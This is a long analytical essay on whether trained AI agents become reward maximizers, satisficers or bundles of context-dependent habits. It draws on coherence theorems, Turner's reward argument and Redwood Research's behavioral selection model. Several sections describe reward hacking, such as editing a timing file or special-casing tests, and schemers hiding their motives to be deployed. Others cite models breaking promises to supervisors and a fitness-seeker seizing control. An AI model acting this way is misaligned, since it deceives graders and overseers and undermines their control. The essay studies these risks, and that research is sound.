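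More generally, if a policy sometimes ends in one state and sometimes in another, though it could have reached either each time, it can be optimal only if the two states have equal value. If a chain of such pairs connects all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if all of them have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell show that every policy with this limitation has such a chain. The proof doesn't involve trades or swindlers, and a similar result holds for approximately optimal policies.

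Shah's construction doesn't work here, because the twitches have no value in themselves. Wentworth and Lorell grant that every policy would be optimal for something if one could attach rewards freely to earlier steps, so their result concerns agents that act now for the sake of outcomes much later. It also leaves out uncertainty. They say the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in, which is normally the case for an agent debugging a slow page.

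The theorem assumes that outcomes are what matter to an agent, without explaining why. In training, though, the reward can supply that assumption, because a reward that comes at the end of an episode and depends only on the result assigns a value to each final state.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in 2023. He argued that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies. Dutch book arguments show that inconsistent probabilities can lead someone to accept bets that are certain to lose, but this constrains beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem deals with dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

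Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference, in which case it has a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

There is a money pump for this agent as well. It starts with the egg and a dollar, and someone offers the album in exchange. It doesn't prefer what it already has, so it may accept. Someone then offers the egg alone for the album, and again it may accept, which leaves it a dollar poorer. But it doesn't have to make both swaps, and Thornley gives a rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

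The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the rule required keeping the album when the agent preferred the egg alone. The agent also prefers the egg and a dollar to the egg alone, so by transitivity both later options would be worse than what it began with. It would have foreseen this and refused the first swap.

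Shah considers this a technical version of his own point, that no theorem can establish that an agent has preferences at all. Wentworth and Lorell answer such objections by arguing that coherence is about *revealed* preferences, the ones that show up in choices, and that an agent with gaps still has those.

As far as I can tell from the layouts example, that reply doesn't save the stronger claim. An agent with gaps between A, B and C could reasonably keep whichever it had. The theorem correctly implies that this agent isn't steering towards any particular layout, but the agent hasn't lost anything by its own standards. Thornley's rule also requires the agent to remember the options it rejected, whereas the agent in the toy theorem has no memory apart from the current state. So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. This doesn't settle whether training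 would leave such gaps in place.

### Which satisficers are coherent

Coherence doesn't exclude satisficing. If the web-page agent's utility is a pass/fail function like Sniedovich's, it maximizes its probability of getting the page under 200 milliseconds, so it satisfies all four axioms. Given a choice between a repair that averages 180 milliseconds with a 95% chance of success and one that averages 130 with an 80% chance, it chooses the first. An agent that maximizes average speed chooses the second. Neither agent is open to a money pump, so the coherence argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

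A coherent satisficer that doesn't care about speed can still work relentlessly to become more certain that it has met its target. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the testing tool misread the 180, so stopping at step 20 has an expected utility of 0.98. If using the other 30 steps to test again and widen the margin would raise this to 0.99, the agent will carry on unless its utility function penalizes those steps by more than 0.01. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a similar example in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), where an agent that wants a limited number of paperclips obsessively counts the ones it has.

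This argument applies more strongly to a satisficer that picks arbitrarily among acceptable options. If two repairs both bring the page to 180 milliseconds, but one takes 5 steps and the other takes 25, an agent that chooses by coin toss uses 15 steps on average. Always choosing the 5-step repair is better if the agent has any use for the spare steps, but otherwise the coin toss wastes nothing.

The steps needed to compare options matter too. If finding out which repair is quicker takes 12 steps, then checking first and doing the quicker repair takes 17 in total, and the coin toss is better. Herbert Simon made this point about the effort of searching, and it means that a maximizer can act in a way that looks like careless satisficing.

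### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument is about a satisficer that accepts any plan whose *expected* utility reaches a target. If it values paperclips and its target is 9, it is content with a 90% chance of having made ten. Now let it consider rewriting itself:

$$E[U \mid \text{it becomes a maximizer of } U] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{it remains a satisficer}]$$

This holds because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for worlds where others punish maximizers.) So if some plan reaches the target, a satisficer can also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting the maximizer handle the plan. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is easier.

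One of Armstrong's readers described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected total of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. She knows that after winning she would take the 9, since that is enough, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for 10, for an expected total of 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another reader noted that she wouldn't need to if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it.

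Sally's preferences violate independence, much as the Allais choices do. She treats 9 and 10 paperclips as equally good when they are certain, but not when each is one outcome of a coin toss. The violation disappears if her utility is the number of paperclips capped at 9, because winning 10 is then worth no more than winning 9, before or after the toss, and she has no reason to change her mind.

The two kinds of satisficer also value long shots differently. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 paperclips has an expected value of 10, which meets a target of 9 expected paperclips. If the agent's utility is capped at 9, the same gamble is worth only 0.009. An agent with the cap would therefore have good reason not to hand control to a paperclip maximizer that takes such gambles. But this agent already maximizes the capped quantity, as Armstrong replied to a reader who proposed something similar.

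The title of Armstrong's post overstates its argument. If the agent can also reach its target by remaining a satisficer, it is indifferent between doing so and becoming a maximizer, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. The argument does establish that this kind of satisficer's goal gives it no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer or creating one. The web-page agent might meet its target by launching a script that keeps shortening load times indefinitely. A related worry is that an agent would become a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty. In a 2026 discussion of open-ended goals, Jemal Young replied that this worry lacks empirical support so far and that models trained to be helpful do stop.

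### When training removes an inconsistency

AI Impacts suggests that coherence pressure can change an agent from within only if the agent detects an inconsistency in its preferences, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its preferences. Gradient descent doesn't require most of these conditions, because the training algorithm alters the agent whether or not the agent notices the inconsistency. But the algorithm responds only to reward, so updates will act against an inconsistency only if it lowers reward in training episodes.

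Take the agent that converts images in a circle. Suppose the situation comes up at most once per episode, in a fraction $f$ of episodes. The agent then goes in a circle with probability $p$, which loses $\Delta$ of reward. If a single parameter controls the choice, as in the earlier example of stopping and continuing, the average gradient against the habit is $f\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. With $p = 0.5$:

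| How often it comes up in training | Reward lost by circling | Gradient against circling |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 2 | 0.5 |
| One episode in 1,000 | 2 | 0.0005 |
| Every episode | 0 | 0 |
| Never | 2, if it did come up | 0 |

*Agency and Coherence* describes training as a gentler pressure than a world full of exploitative rivals, but one that adds up over enough training. That is true of the habit that comes up once in 1,000 episodes, but not where the gradient is zero, however long training lasts. Real networks share parameters between many choices, so correcting one habit can also change another that never reduced reward, though not necessarily for the better.

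The same test applies to Thornley's gaps. Reward is a single number, so it ranks any two episodes, even when the agent has no preference between them. If choosing arbitrarily between the egg and the album loses 0.1 of reward on average, updates will push the agent towards the one that earns more. If both earn the same, the gap can remain.

Pretraining can even work against coherence. A language model will predict what people write more accurately if it reproduces both of the usual choices in the Allais paradox than if it changes one to make them consistent.

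Reward also doesn't have to produce anything like a general goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever patterns led to rewarded actions, and one of these might be as narrow as closing a bracket after opening one.

### Broader training and longer episodes

Broader training exposes more inconsistencies, because more of them come up at least occasionally. Longer episodes can also make a previously harmless habit hurt performance.

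Suppose an agent is rewarded for each millisecond it saves and gets 50 steps per page. Its last 8 steps on a news page save 10 milliseconds, while 8 more steps on a shopping page would save another 25. With a separate limit for each page, the best it can do is spend all 50 steps on each. If both pages are instead part of one episode with 100 steps, an agent that still spends 50 on each gives up 15 milliseconds, because it could move 8 steps from the news page to the shopping page. To maximize reward, it now has to divide the steps so that one more step would save the same amount of time on either page. Training can correct the habit of splitting steps evenly because that habit now reduces reward.

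Long episodes can also make small amounts of waste hard to train away. In a 500-step episode with a pass/fail reward at the end, 3 wasted steps will rarely change the result. If they turn a pass into a failure once in 200 episodes, they lower the average reward by 0.005, and the gradient against the habit at $p = 0.5$ is only 0.00125. Random variation in which episodes pass could easily obscure a gradient that small for a long time. So long-horizon training should be best at removing inconsistencies that compound or that regularly determine whether the task succeeds.

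I therefore expect broad, long-horizon training to push agents towards maximizing expected reward in the kinds of situations it covers, whether or not they represent reward or aim at it. Whether they also maximize speed depends on the reward. If every millisecond saved earns reward, training pushes the web-page agent to keep working at step 20. If only a pass earns reward, training pushes it to use the remaining 30 steps only when they make a pass more likely.

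## The case that training builds context-dependent heuristics

Reward changes what a network computes but need not become the network's goal, so a policy can get a lot of reward without pursuing it. The web-page agent might keep working to its last step only because it compresses every image it comes across, a habit that happened to increase reward during training. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should expect agents of this kind.

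### What reward does to a policy

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the web-page agent were a reward optimizer, it would choose a slow page that the timing tool scores as fast over a fast page that the tool scores as slow. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it.

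Turner's main example is eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: it will be fun to see my friends, the shop is nearby, the slice is in front of me and I'm hungry. None of these thoughts is about reward. If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and you would have moved a little closer to caring about reward for its own sake.

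Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens routines such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of the robot's view. The robot may later work out that pressing the button would make it press the button more in future, but nothing in its training has made it want that. If it cares about getting trash into cans, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that spends its time pressing the button collects less trash.

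This fits the policy-gradient formula, where reward only scales the change in the parameters. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or predict it. But the formula doesn't quite support the claim that reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action. The gradient points towards whichever small parameter change makes the action more probable, which may not strengthen the computation that produced it. Turner corrected the essay on this point in November 2022, weakening the claim to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

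*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) gives some support to the stronger version. The experimenters prompted a model to cheat on coding tasks by special-casing the tests, discarded every response that cheated, and trained the model to imitate the rest without the prompt. The model then cheated more often, even though none of the responses it was trained on had cheated. In about half of those responses the reasoning mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model may have learned the reasoning as well as the answers. This is stronger evidence about the reasoning a model writes down than about the hidden computation that produces it, which a gradient might change in some other way.

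### Why selection for reward need not produce reward-seeking

Turner argues that training selects as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as it does for seeking reward itself. This is his reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get reward, so it should select for agents that want it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things all earn the same reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. These arguments show that the objection is incomplete, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely.

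Some algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward. *Value iteration*, for example, estimates how good each state is and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner thinks such guarantees are irrelevant in practice because they depend on the learner covering every possibility. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and if it never tries the drug, it gets no update towards it.

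In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without using a model that predicts the results of its actions. This excludes the full AlphaGo, which uses programmed search. The essay also says that Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. That is a large gap now, since a pretrained model has been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

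### Policies that work out what will earn reward

One reply is that an agent with a good understanding of its situation earns more by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by just trying to do the task. The difference shows up wherever the two come apart in training. Say that the timing tool is faulty in 4% of episodes, so that it fails every honest repair but passes an agent that fools it. An agent that only tries to speed up the page loses those episodes, and an agent that does what it expects the tool to reward wins them. With a pass/fail reward and a single parameter controlling the choice, the average gradient towards fooling the tool at $p = 0.5$ is:

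$$0.04 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.01$$

However, a narrow habit of exploiting that one fault would gain just as much. The calculation favours a general interest in reward only if the faults vary. If there are 40 different faults, each in 0.1% of episodes, a habit that exploits one of them gets a gradient of 0.00025. A general habit of working out what the tool rewards gets 0.01, because all 40 faults strengthen it. Turner's essay acknowledges that, across a broad range of tasks, thinking about reward could benefit from all of them while each specialized routine benefits only from its own. He notes that the same training also favours simply doing the rewarded activities.

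*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence that something like this happens. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

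| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also tended to grow over training across 14 coding evaluations, though by different amounts. That is hard to square with a patchwork of habits that takes no account of the grader. Breaking a promise isn't quite Turner's test, because the model still completes the task. One transcript comes closer: a user asked for an odd number, a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. (The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how common such choices are.)

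Højmark and colleagues also point out that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary conversation, and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments. Working out what the grader wants would then be a context-dependent heuristic. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the opposite case, a model that cheats by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever considering how its work is scored. We therefore can't tell from cheating alone which kind of policy a model has.

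### Planning inside a model-free policy

Restricting the argument to model-free methods gives it limited protection, because "model-free" describes the training algorithm, not the network it produces. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between two levers, the left of which gives a reward more often. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If the reward rates then swap, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its parameters.

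Now give the network a memory, feed it the results of its past pulls, and let the levers swap during training. The same algorithm can produce a network that switches levers after a run of failures, with no further change to its parameters. For example, if the better lever pays 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3. If a swap starts out with a probability of 2%, its odds become better than even after five failures in a row:

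$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 1.4$$

A network that behaves as if it made this calculation is tracking where the reward is, even though its training algorithm contains no model of the levers. The case for heuristics therefore needs an assumption about the tasks as well as the algorithm, such as that the tasks are predictable enough for fixed habits to do well. Conversely, a network can learn to imitate the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, and then produce them by habit.

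Defenders of Turner's view answer that an agent able to foresee its own training might steer it. Suppose an agent has so far earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and can now enter a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If it cares about raspberries and foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may stay out of the maze, and training would then have no blueberry episodes to learn from. Critics reply that an agent capable of predicting the update could also predict the reward, and would go and get it. But this assumes that the agent already plans for reward, which is the point in dispute. The critics are right about systems programmed to plan for reward, but a planner that emerged during training might plan for raspberries instead.

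### Researchers select too

In addition to the selection done by the gradient, researchers select among training methods, keeping the ones that score well across many domains and abandoning the rest. If a method reliably left its agents with habits that missed large rewards, another method would probably replace it. Whether a method is guaranteed to find the best policy may therefore matter less than whether people keep improving the methods until they find better policies.

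That is a good reason to expect future agents to collect more of the available reward, but a weaker reason to expect them to be reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because researchers select on scores, just as the gradient does. Researchers also care about how much computing power a policy needs, and a set of habits could need less than careful planning does.

### A model of which motives get selected

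Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined these possibilities in one framework in December 2025. Their behavioral selection model treats an agent's behaviour as the product of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what it does, from simple reflexes to long-term plans.

To predict which patterns will gain influence, the model draws a causal graph of what their actions bring about. For a coding agent, the main path might be:

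the agent changes the code → the tests pass → the grader gives a high reward → training strengthens the pattern behind the change → the pattern influences the deployed agent → the deployed agent affects the world

Three families of motive can take a pattern along this path equally well. They differ in which part of the path the pattern cares about:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something just before selection, such as reward.
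- A *schemer* wants something that comes after selection, such as long-term power, and seeks selection as a means to it.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of motives that mostly concern earlier points on the path, such as passing tests or telling users what they want to hear. None of them is about selection, but together they lead to it.

Suppose the web-page agent has 5 steps left in an episode, the page still takes 230 milliseconds to load, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the tool reports a time under 200. Actually speeding up the page has a 30% chance of earning the reward. But the tool reads the time from a file the agent can edit, and writing "180" in that file would earn the reward every time.

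A fitness-seeker edits the file because a pass brings reward. A schemer that wants control over computing resources years from now edits it because a failure might lead training to weaken its influence. A kludge edits it because earlier episodes rewarded it for changing any file that kept a test from passing. All three receive a reward of 1. If the policy averages a reward of 0.5 from this point, the edit has an advantage of +0.5 regardless of motive.

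They come apart when circumstances change. Idealized versions might behave like this:

| Change | Seeks reward in the episode | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is locked, but the tool has some other fault | Looks for the new fault | Looks for it if passing still helps it get selected | May keep trying the file, or go back to repairing the page |
| Developers credibly offer full reward for sabotage, after which they will withdraw the agent | Accepts | Declines, because it wants to be deployed | Depends on which habit the offer triggers |
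| The agent is at work and nobody is scoring it | Unclear; it may act as if it were still in training | Pursues its later goal if it safely can | Carries on with its usual habits |

None of the three optimizes speed beyond the pass mark, so they all look like satisficers on speed, although the fitness-seeker is maximizing its chance of a reward.

### What decides between the motives

If several motives earn the same reward, other factors must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) starts with simplicity. Every kind of task reinforces a single goal that applies everywhere, as with the 40 faults above, whereas each piece of a kludge is reinforced only by its own kind of task. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers, but schemers need an extra piece of reasoning, such as "seek reward only as long as this serves my later goal".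 If that condition never affects behaviour in training, it may atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker.

However, the reward gradient does not weaken unused reasoning, just as it does not remove a harmless inconsistency. The reasoning would atrophy only through some other cause, such as a training penalty on large parameters or updates for other tasks that happened to overwrite it.

Speed is one such cause when thinking uses time or text that the agent could use for the task. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (Woodruff and Mallen, 2026) makes this argument against agents that think about rewards in later episodes when doing so doesn't change their current actions. The argument can also favour a kludge over a fitness-seeker. An agent with 5 steps left can edit the file out of habit immediately, while one that first investigates how the tool works has fewer steps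 left to act. The difference would be smaller if the second agent could remember the results of earlier reasoning.

The starting model also matters, because a motive that never comes up in training can't gain influence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* observes that a model in training explores different reasons for acting as well as different actions, and that reward provides little information about the reasons. Woodruff and Mallen suggest that language models may begin with a broad idea of themselves, because people usually write about an AI as one thing with one name. A model that came to value reward might then value it for every copy of itself, and only later narrow this to reward in the current episode.

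Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught models a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then put them through reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The models learned to cheat on coding tasks, but on written tasks that looked nothing like those environments, they cheated less than the original model did after the same reinforcement learning. The rule held up best on tasks unlike the ones where cheating had been rewarded, which is roughly what one would expect if the training had built habits tied to particular circumstances.

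Developers also select against motives that are easy to notice when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike its behavior. An agent that wants reward in the current episode has no stake in being released, so it may reveal its motive, while one that wants to be deployed has a reason to hide it. Woodruff and Mallen tentatively put 55% on reward-seekers caring only about the current episode, 25% on their caring about later episodes and protecting that motive from training, and 20% on their caring about later episodes without protecting it. These figures compare kinds of reward-seeker and don't measure how likely reward-seekers are relative to kludges.

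### Kinds of fitness-seeker

Redwood Research also divides fitness-seekers by what exactly they seek. One kind wants reward in the current episode. Another wants to influence what the deployed agent does, even at the cost of reward now. A third cares only about the *return* on its current action, meaning the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

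Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so seeking return is the same as seeking the episode's reward.

Proximal policy optimization limits how much each update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20% of its current value, which could make an agent less of a maximizer. Beyond some point, a higher return doesn't strengthen an action any further. Suppose a careful action always has an advantage of +1, while a gamble has an advantage of +20 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. The gamble is better on average, at 1.1 against 1. But if an advantage of 1 in either direction is enough to reach the limit, training favours the careful action, because its probability rises by 20% every time, while the gamble's rises by 20%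 one time in ten and falls by 20% the other nine.

Redwood Research suggests that this might produce an agent that maximizes a capped function of its return, like the agent that stops valuing paperclips after the ninth. This isn't strictly satisficing, because the cap comes from the size of an update, not from any requirement of the task. But the agent could behave similarly, passing up a higher average return for a more dependable gain.

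Fitness-seekers may also want fairly little. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that developers could satisfy many of them with few resources by giving them the reward. It also warns that a sufficiently capable one might still take control by force to make sure it gets the reward. That would be a more dangerous version of Armstrong's agent, which keeps counting its paperclips.

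All of this concerns the motives an agent has when training ends. The behavioral selection model largely leaves out what happens if the agent then reflects on those motives, or if copies of it share ideas with one another. An agent that could examine itself and decide what it wanted might not keep a patchwork of habits for long.

### Building a brain from a genome

Evolution and gradient descent act on different things, which complicates Turner's comparison of the two. Evolution can change a brain only by changing the genome, which contains the instructions for growing it, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes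 at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that natural selection favours simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does, because everything has to fit through the genome. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so natural selection sometimes built people who care about being honest. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate patterns of conversation. Their self-described wild guess is that Llama is an enormous collection of relatively shallow patterns that overlap and interact, along with some deeper structures. They limit this guess to the models of 2024, and by August 2025 they found newer ones less shallow.

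*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) applies the comparison to planning. Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation to use before it acts. If it can do 100 units of work and compares 10 plans, it has at most 10 units for each plan, whereas a direct rule could use all 100 to recognize the situation. The usual argument for expecting search is that a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of responses. A programmer trying to write the shortest program would often write a search for that reason, and evolution faces a similar demand, but a shorter description doesn't reduce the computation a network has to do.

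### Whether gradient descent still favours search

Compactness may matter even when training doesn't explicitly reward it. Suppose a network has 10 parameters, each either 0 or 1. A policy that requires specific values for 4 of them leaves 6 free, so $2^6 = 64$ settings produce it, while a policy that requires specific values for 7 leaves 3 free, so only 8 settings produce it. Randomly chosen parameters would be eight times as likely to produce the first policy. If a general search procedure needs fewer parameters than a long list of habits, it should be easier to find.

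But gradient descent doesn't choose settings at random, and people disagree about how far this picture applies to it. One answer, from the discussion of Vendrov's essay, is that large networks generalize because training finds functions that are small in a certain mathematical sense, which is different from having a short description.

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the coherence theorem about final states, thinks Vendrov's notion of search is too narrow. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free hour, then picks whichever store is close to where they will be, rather than scoring every possible trip. Choosing the hour first rules out most plans without examining them, and the same method works for a dentist's appointment or a visit to the cinema. Vendrov acknowledges two of Wentworth's arguments, that some shortcuts are useful for many different goals and that search can be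 used recursively to solve smaller parts of a problem. A network that learned such a procedure could use it on many tasks without comparing whole plans.

This dispute is partly about words, since Vendrov would call the shopper's reasoning "not very search-like". The substantive disagreement is whether a network learns one planning procedure that accepts many goals or a separate routine for each kind of task. Vendrov grants that search could do better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in mazes that change every time. He also grants that a network without search might still represent an outcome and steer towards it, as a thermostat does by comparing the temperature with a set point. The size of the genome therefore gives some reason to expect less search from gradient descent than from evolution, but the variety of the training tasks could easily outweigh it.

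The comparison also weakens Turner's argument from evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, and one would have been hard to encode in a 750-megabyte genome that specifies how to grow a body. A pretrained language model can already explain what a grader is, so training doesn't have to build the idea of reward from nothing before connecting it to the model's choices. Evolution's failure to produce animals that pursue fitness is therefore weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning will produce language models that pursue reward.

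Written reasoning also makes search easier. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama performs at most about 500 sequential steps for each word or word fragment it produces. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts can use the results of those steps in thousands more. It can then list several fixes for a slow web page, work through what each would do, and choose one, even if it writes each line using only learned heuristics.

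## Whether training shares the multiplicative growth of evolution

Failures also affect evolution and gradient descent differently. A lineage's size is the product of its growth in every generation, so one generation without survivors ends it, whereas training averages reward over episodes. Whether neural networks learn the caution that evolution favors therefore depends partly on which quantities training multiplies and which it adds.

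### Growth under shared risk

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model of this in 2011. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies it to AI agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The model follows a *lineage*, a population of copies that inherit the same behaviour. In each generation, every copy takes one of two actions, and the same action succeeds for all of them. Copies that took it each leave a fixed number of new copies, and the others leave none.

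Suppose every copy of the web-page agent has time for one repair a day. On 80% of days all the slow pages have oversized images, and on the other 20% they all have faulty scripts. No copy can tell in advance which problem the pages will have. Each copy that makes the right repair becomes two, and each copy that makes the wrong one disappears.

If a share $f$ of the copies repairs images, the lineage grows by a factor of $2f$ on an image day and $2(1-f)$ on a script day. Over many days these factors multiply, so the lineage's fate depends on the average of their logarithms, its *long-run growth rate*:

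$$g(f) = \log 2 + 0.8 \log f + 0.2 \log(1-f)$$

This is highest where $0.8/f = 0.2/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.8$. The best lineage matches probabilities, repairing images exactly as often as images are at fault. The table shows what happens to 100 copies over ten days, two of which are script days:

| Share repairing images | Each copy's chance of being right | Copies after ten days |
|---|---|---|
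| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 68% | 687 |
| 95% | 77% | 170 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A copy has the best chance of being right on any given day if it repairs images, but a lineage that always does so dies out on the first script day. Gamblers who reinvest everything they win face the same problem. Kelly showed in 1956 that their wealth grows fastest if they divide it between the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities, and a lineage likewise grows fastest if its copies are divided between images and scripts in proportion to the probability of each kind of day.

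Averaged over all possible ten-day histories, the all-images lineage still grows the most, 110-fold compared with 22-fold for the 80% lineage. That average comes entirely from the 11% chance of ten image days in a row, which would multiply the lineage by 1,024. In every other history it goes extinct. A process that maximizes the average across histories therefore selects the all-images lineage, even though a process that runs through one long history would eliminate it.

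### When hedging stops paying

The 80:20 split depends on two assumptions, that the risk is shared and that failure leaves nothing. If every page had its own fault, independent of the others, 80% of image repairs would succeed every day. The lineage would grow by a steady factor of $2[0.8f + 0.2(1-f)]$, which is highest when every copy repairs images. Brennan and colleagues also work out the cases in between:

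| Conditions | Best share repairing images |
|---|---|
| Same fault for every copy, every day | 0.80 |
| Same fault for every copy on half of days, separate faults otherwise | 0.88 |
| Same fault for every copy on one day in ten | 0.97 |
| Separate faults every day | 1 |
| Same fault every day, but image repairers keep a tenth of their copies on script days | 0.889 |

In the last row, the growth factor on a script day is $2(1 - 0.9f)$ instead of $2(1-f)$, and the best share becomes $0.8/0.9$. If image repairers kept a fifth of their copies on script days, the best share would be 1, so hedging isn't worthwhile here even when a failure destroys 80% of the copies involved. The best share falls to 60% if script repairers keep half of their copies on image days while image repairers keep none on script days.

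Probability matching is thus a special case. A weaker result still holds after the changes, namely that lineages gain from spreading their copies when failures are nearly total and affect many copies at once.

Hedging also differs from stopping at a threshold, since every extra copy adds to the lineage's growth. If each successful copy became four instead of two, $\log 2$ would become $\log 4$ and the best split would still be 80:20. Carmel and Ben-Haim's forager, by contrast, changed its choice when its requirement rose. Hedging and satisficing can even lead to opposite choices. An agent that only needs to make the right repair today, and wants to be as sure as possible of doing so, repairs images every time. Probability matching in an animal or a network is therefore not evidence of satisficing, since it might come from maximizing long-run growth or from copying observed frequencies.

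### Adding rewards to log-odds

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that drawing an action from a stochastic policy is equivalent to drawing a member from a population in which each member always takes one fixed action. A network that repairs images 80% of the time corresponds to a population in which 80% of members always repair images, and each training update corresponds to a generation.

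In a real population, each type's numbers multiply by its *fitness* $w$, the number of copies each member leaves. The logarithm of the ratio between image and script repairers therefore changes by a difference of logarithms:

$$\log\frac{n'_{\text{image}}}{n'_{\text{script}}} = \log\frac{n_{\text{image}}}{n_{\text{script}}} + \log w_{\text{image}} - \log w_{\text{script}}$$

The closest counterpart in training is the *natural policy gradient*, a variant of the policy gradient that judges the size of a step by how far it moves the policy's probabilities and not by how far it moves the parameters. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, write the update for a policy that stores a separate number for each action. It multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the action's expected reward and $\eta$ the step size,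 and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In logarithms:

$$\log\frac{\pi'_{\text{image}}}{\pi'_{\text{script}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{image}}}{\pi_{\text{script}}} + \eta\,(r_{\text{image}} - r_{\text{script}})$$

This update is also multiplicative, but reward corresponds to the *logarithm* of fitness. A type with a fitness of 0 has a log fitness of minus infinity, so it vanishes and cannot return, whereas a reward of 0 multiplies the action's weight by $e^0 = 1$ and leaves it unchanged. Training could reproduce the effect of death only with an infinitely negative reward.

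For very small steps, the update becomes the *replicator equation*, a standard model of natural selection:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

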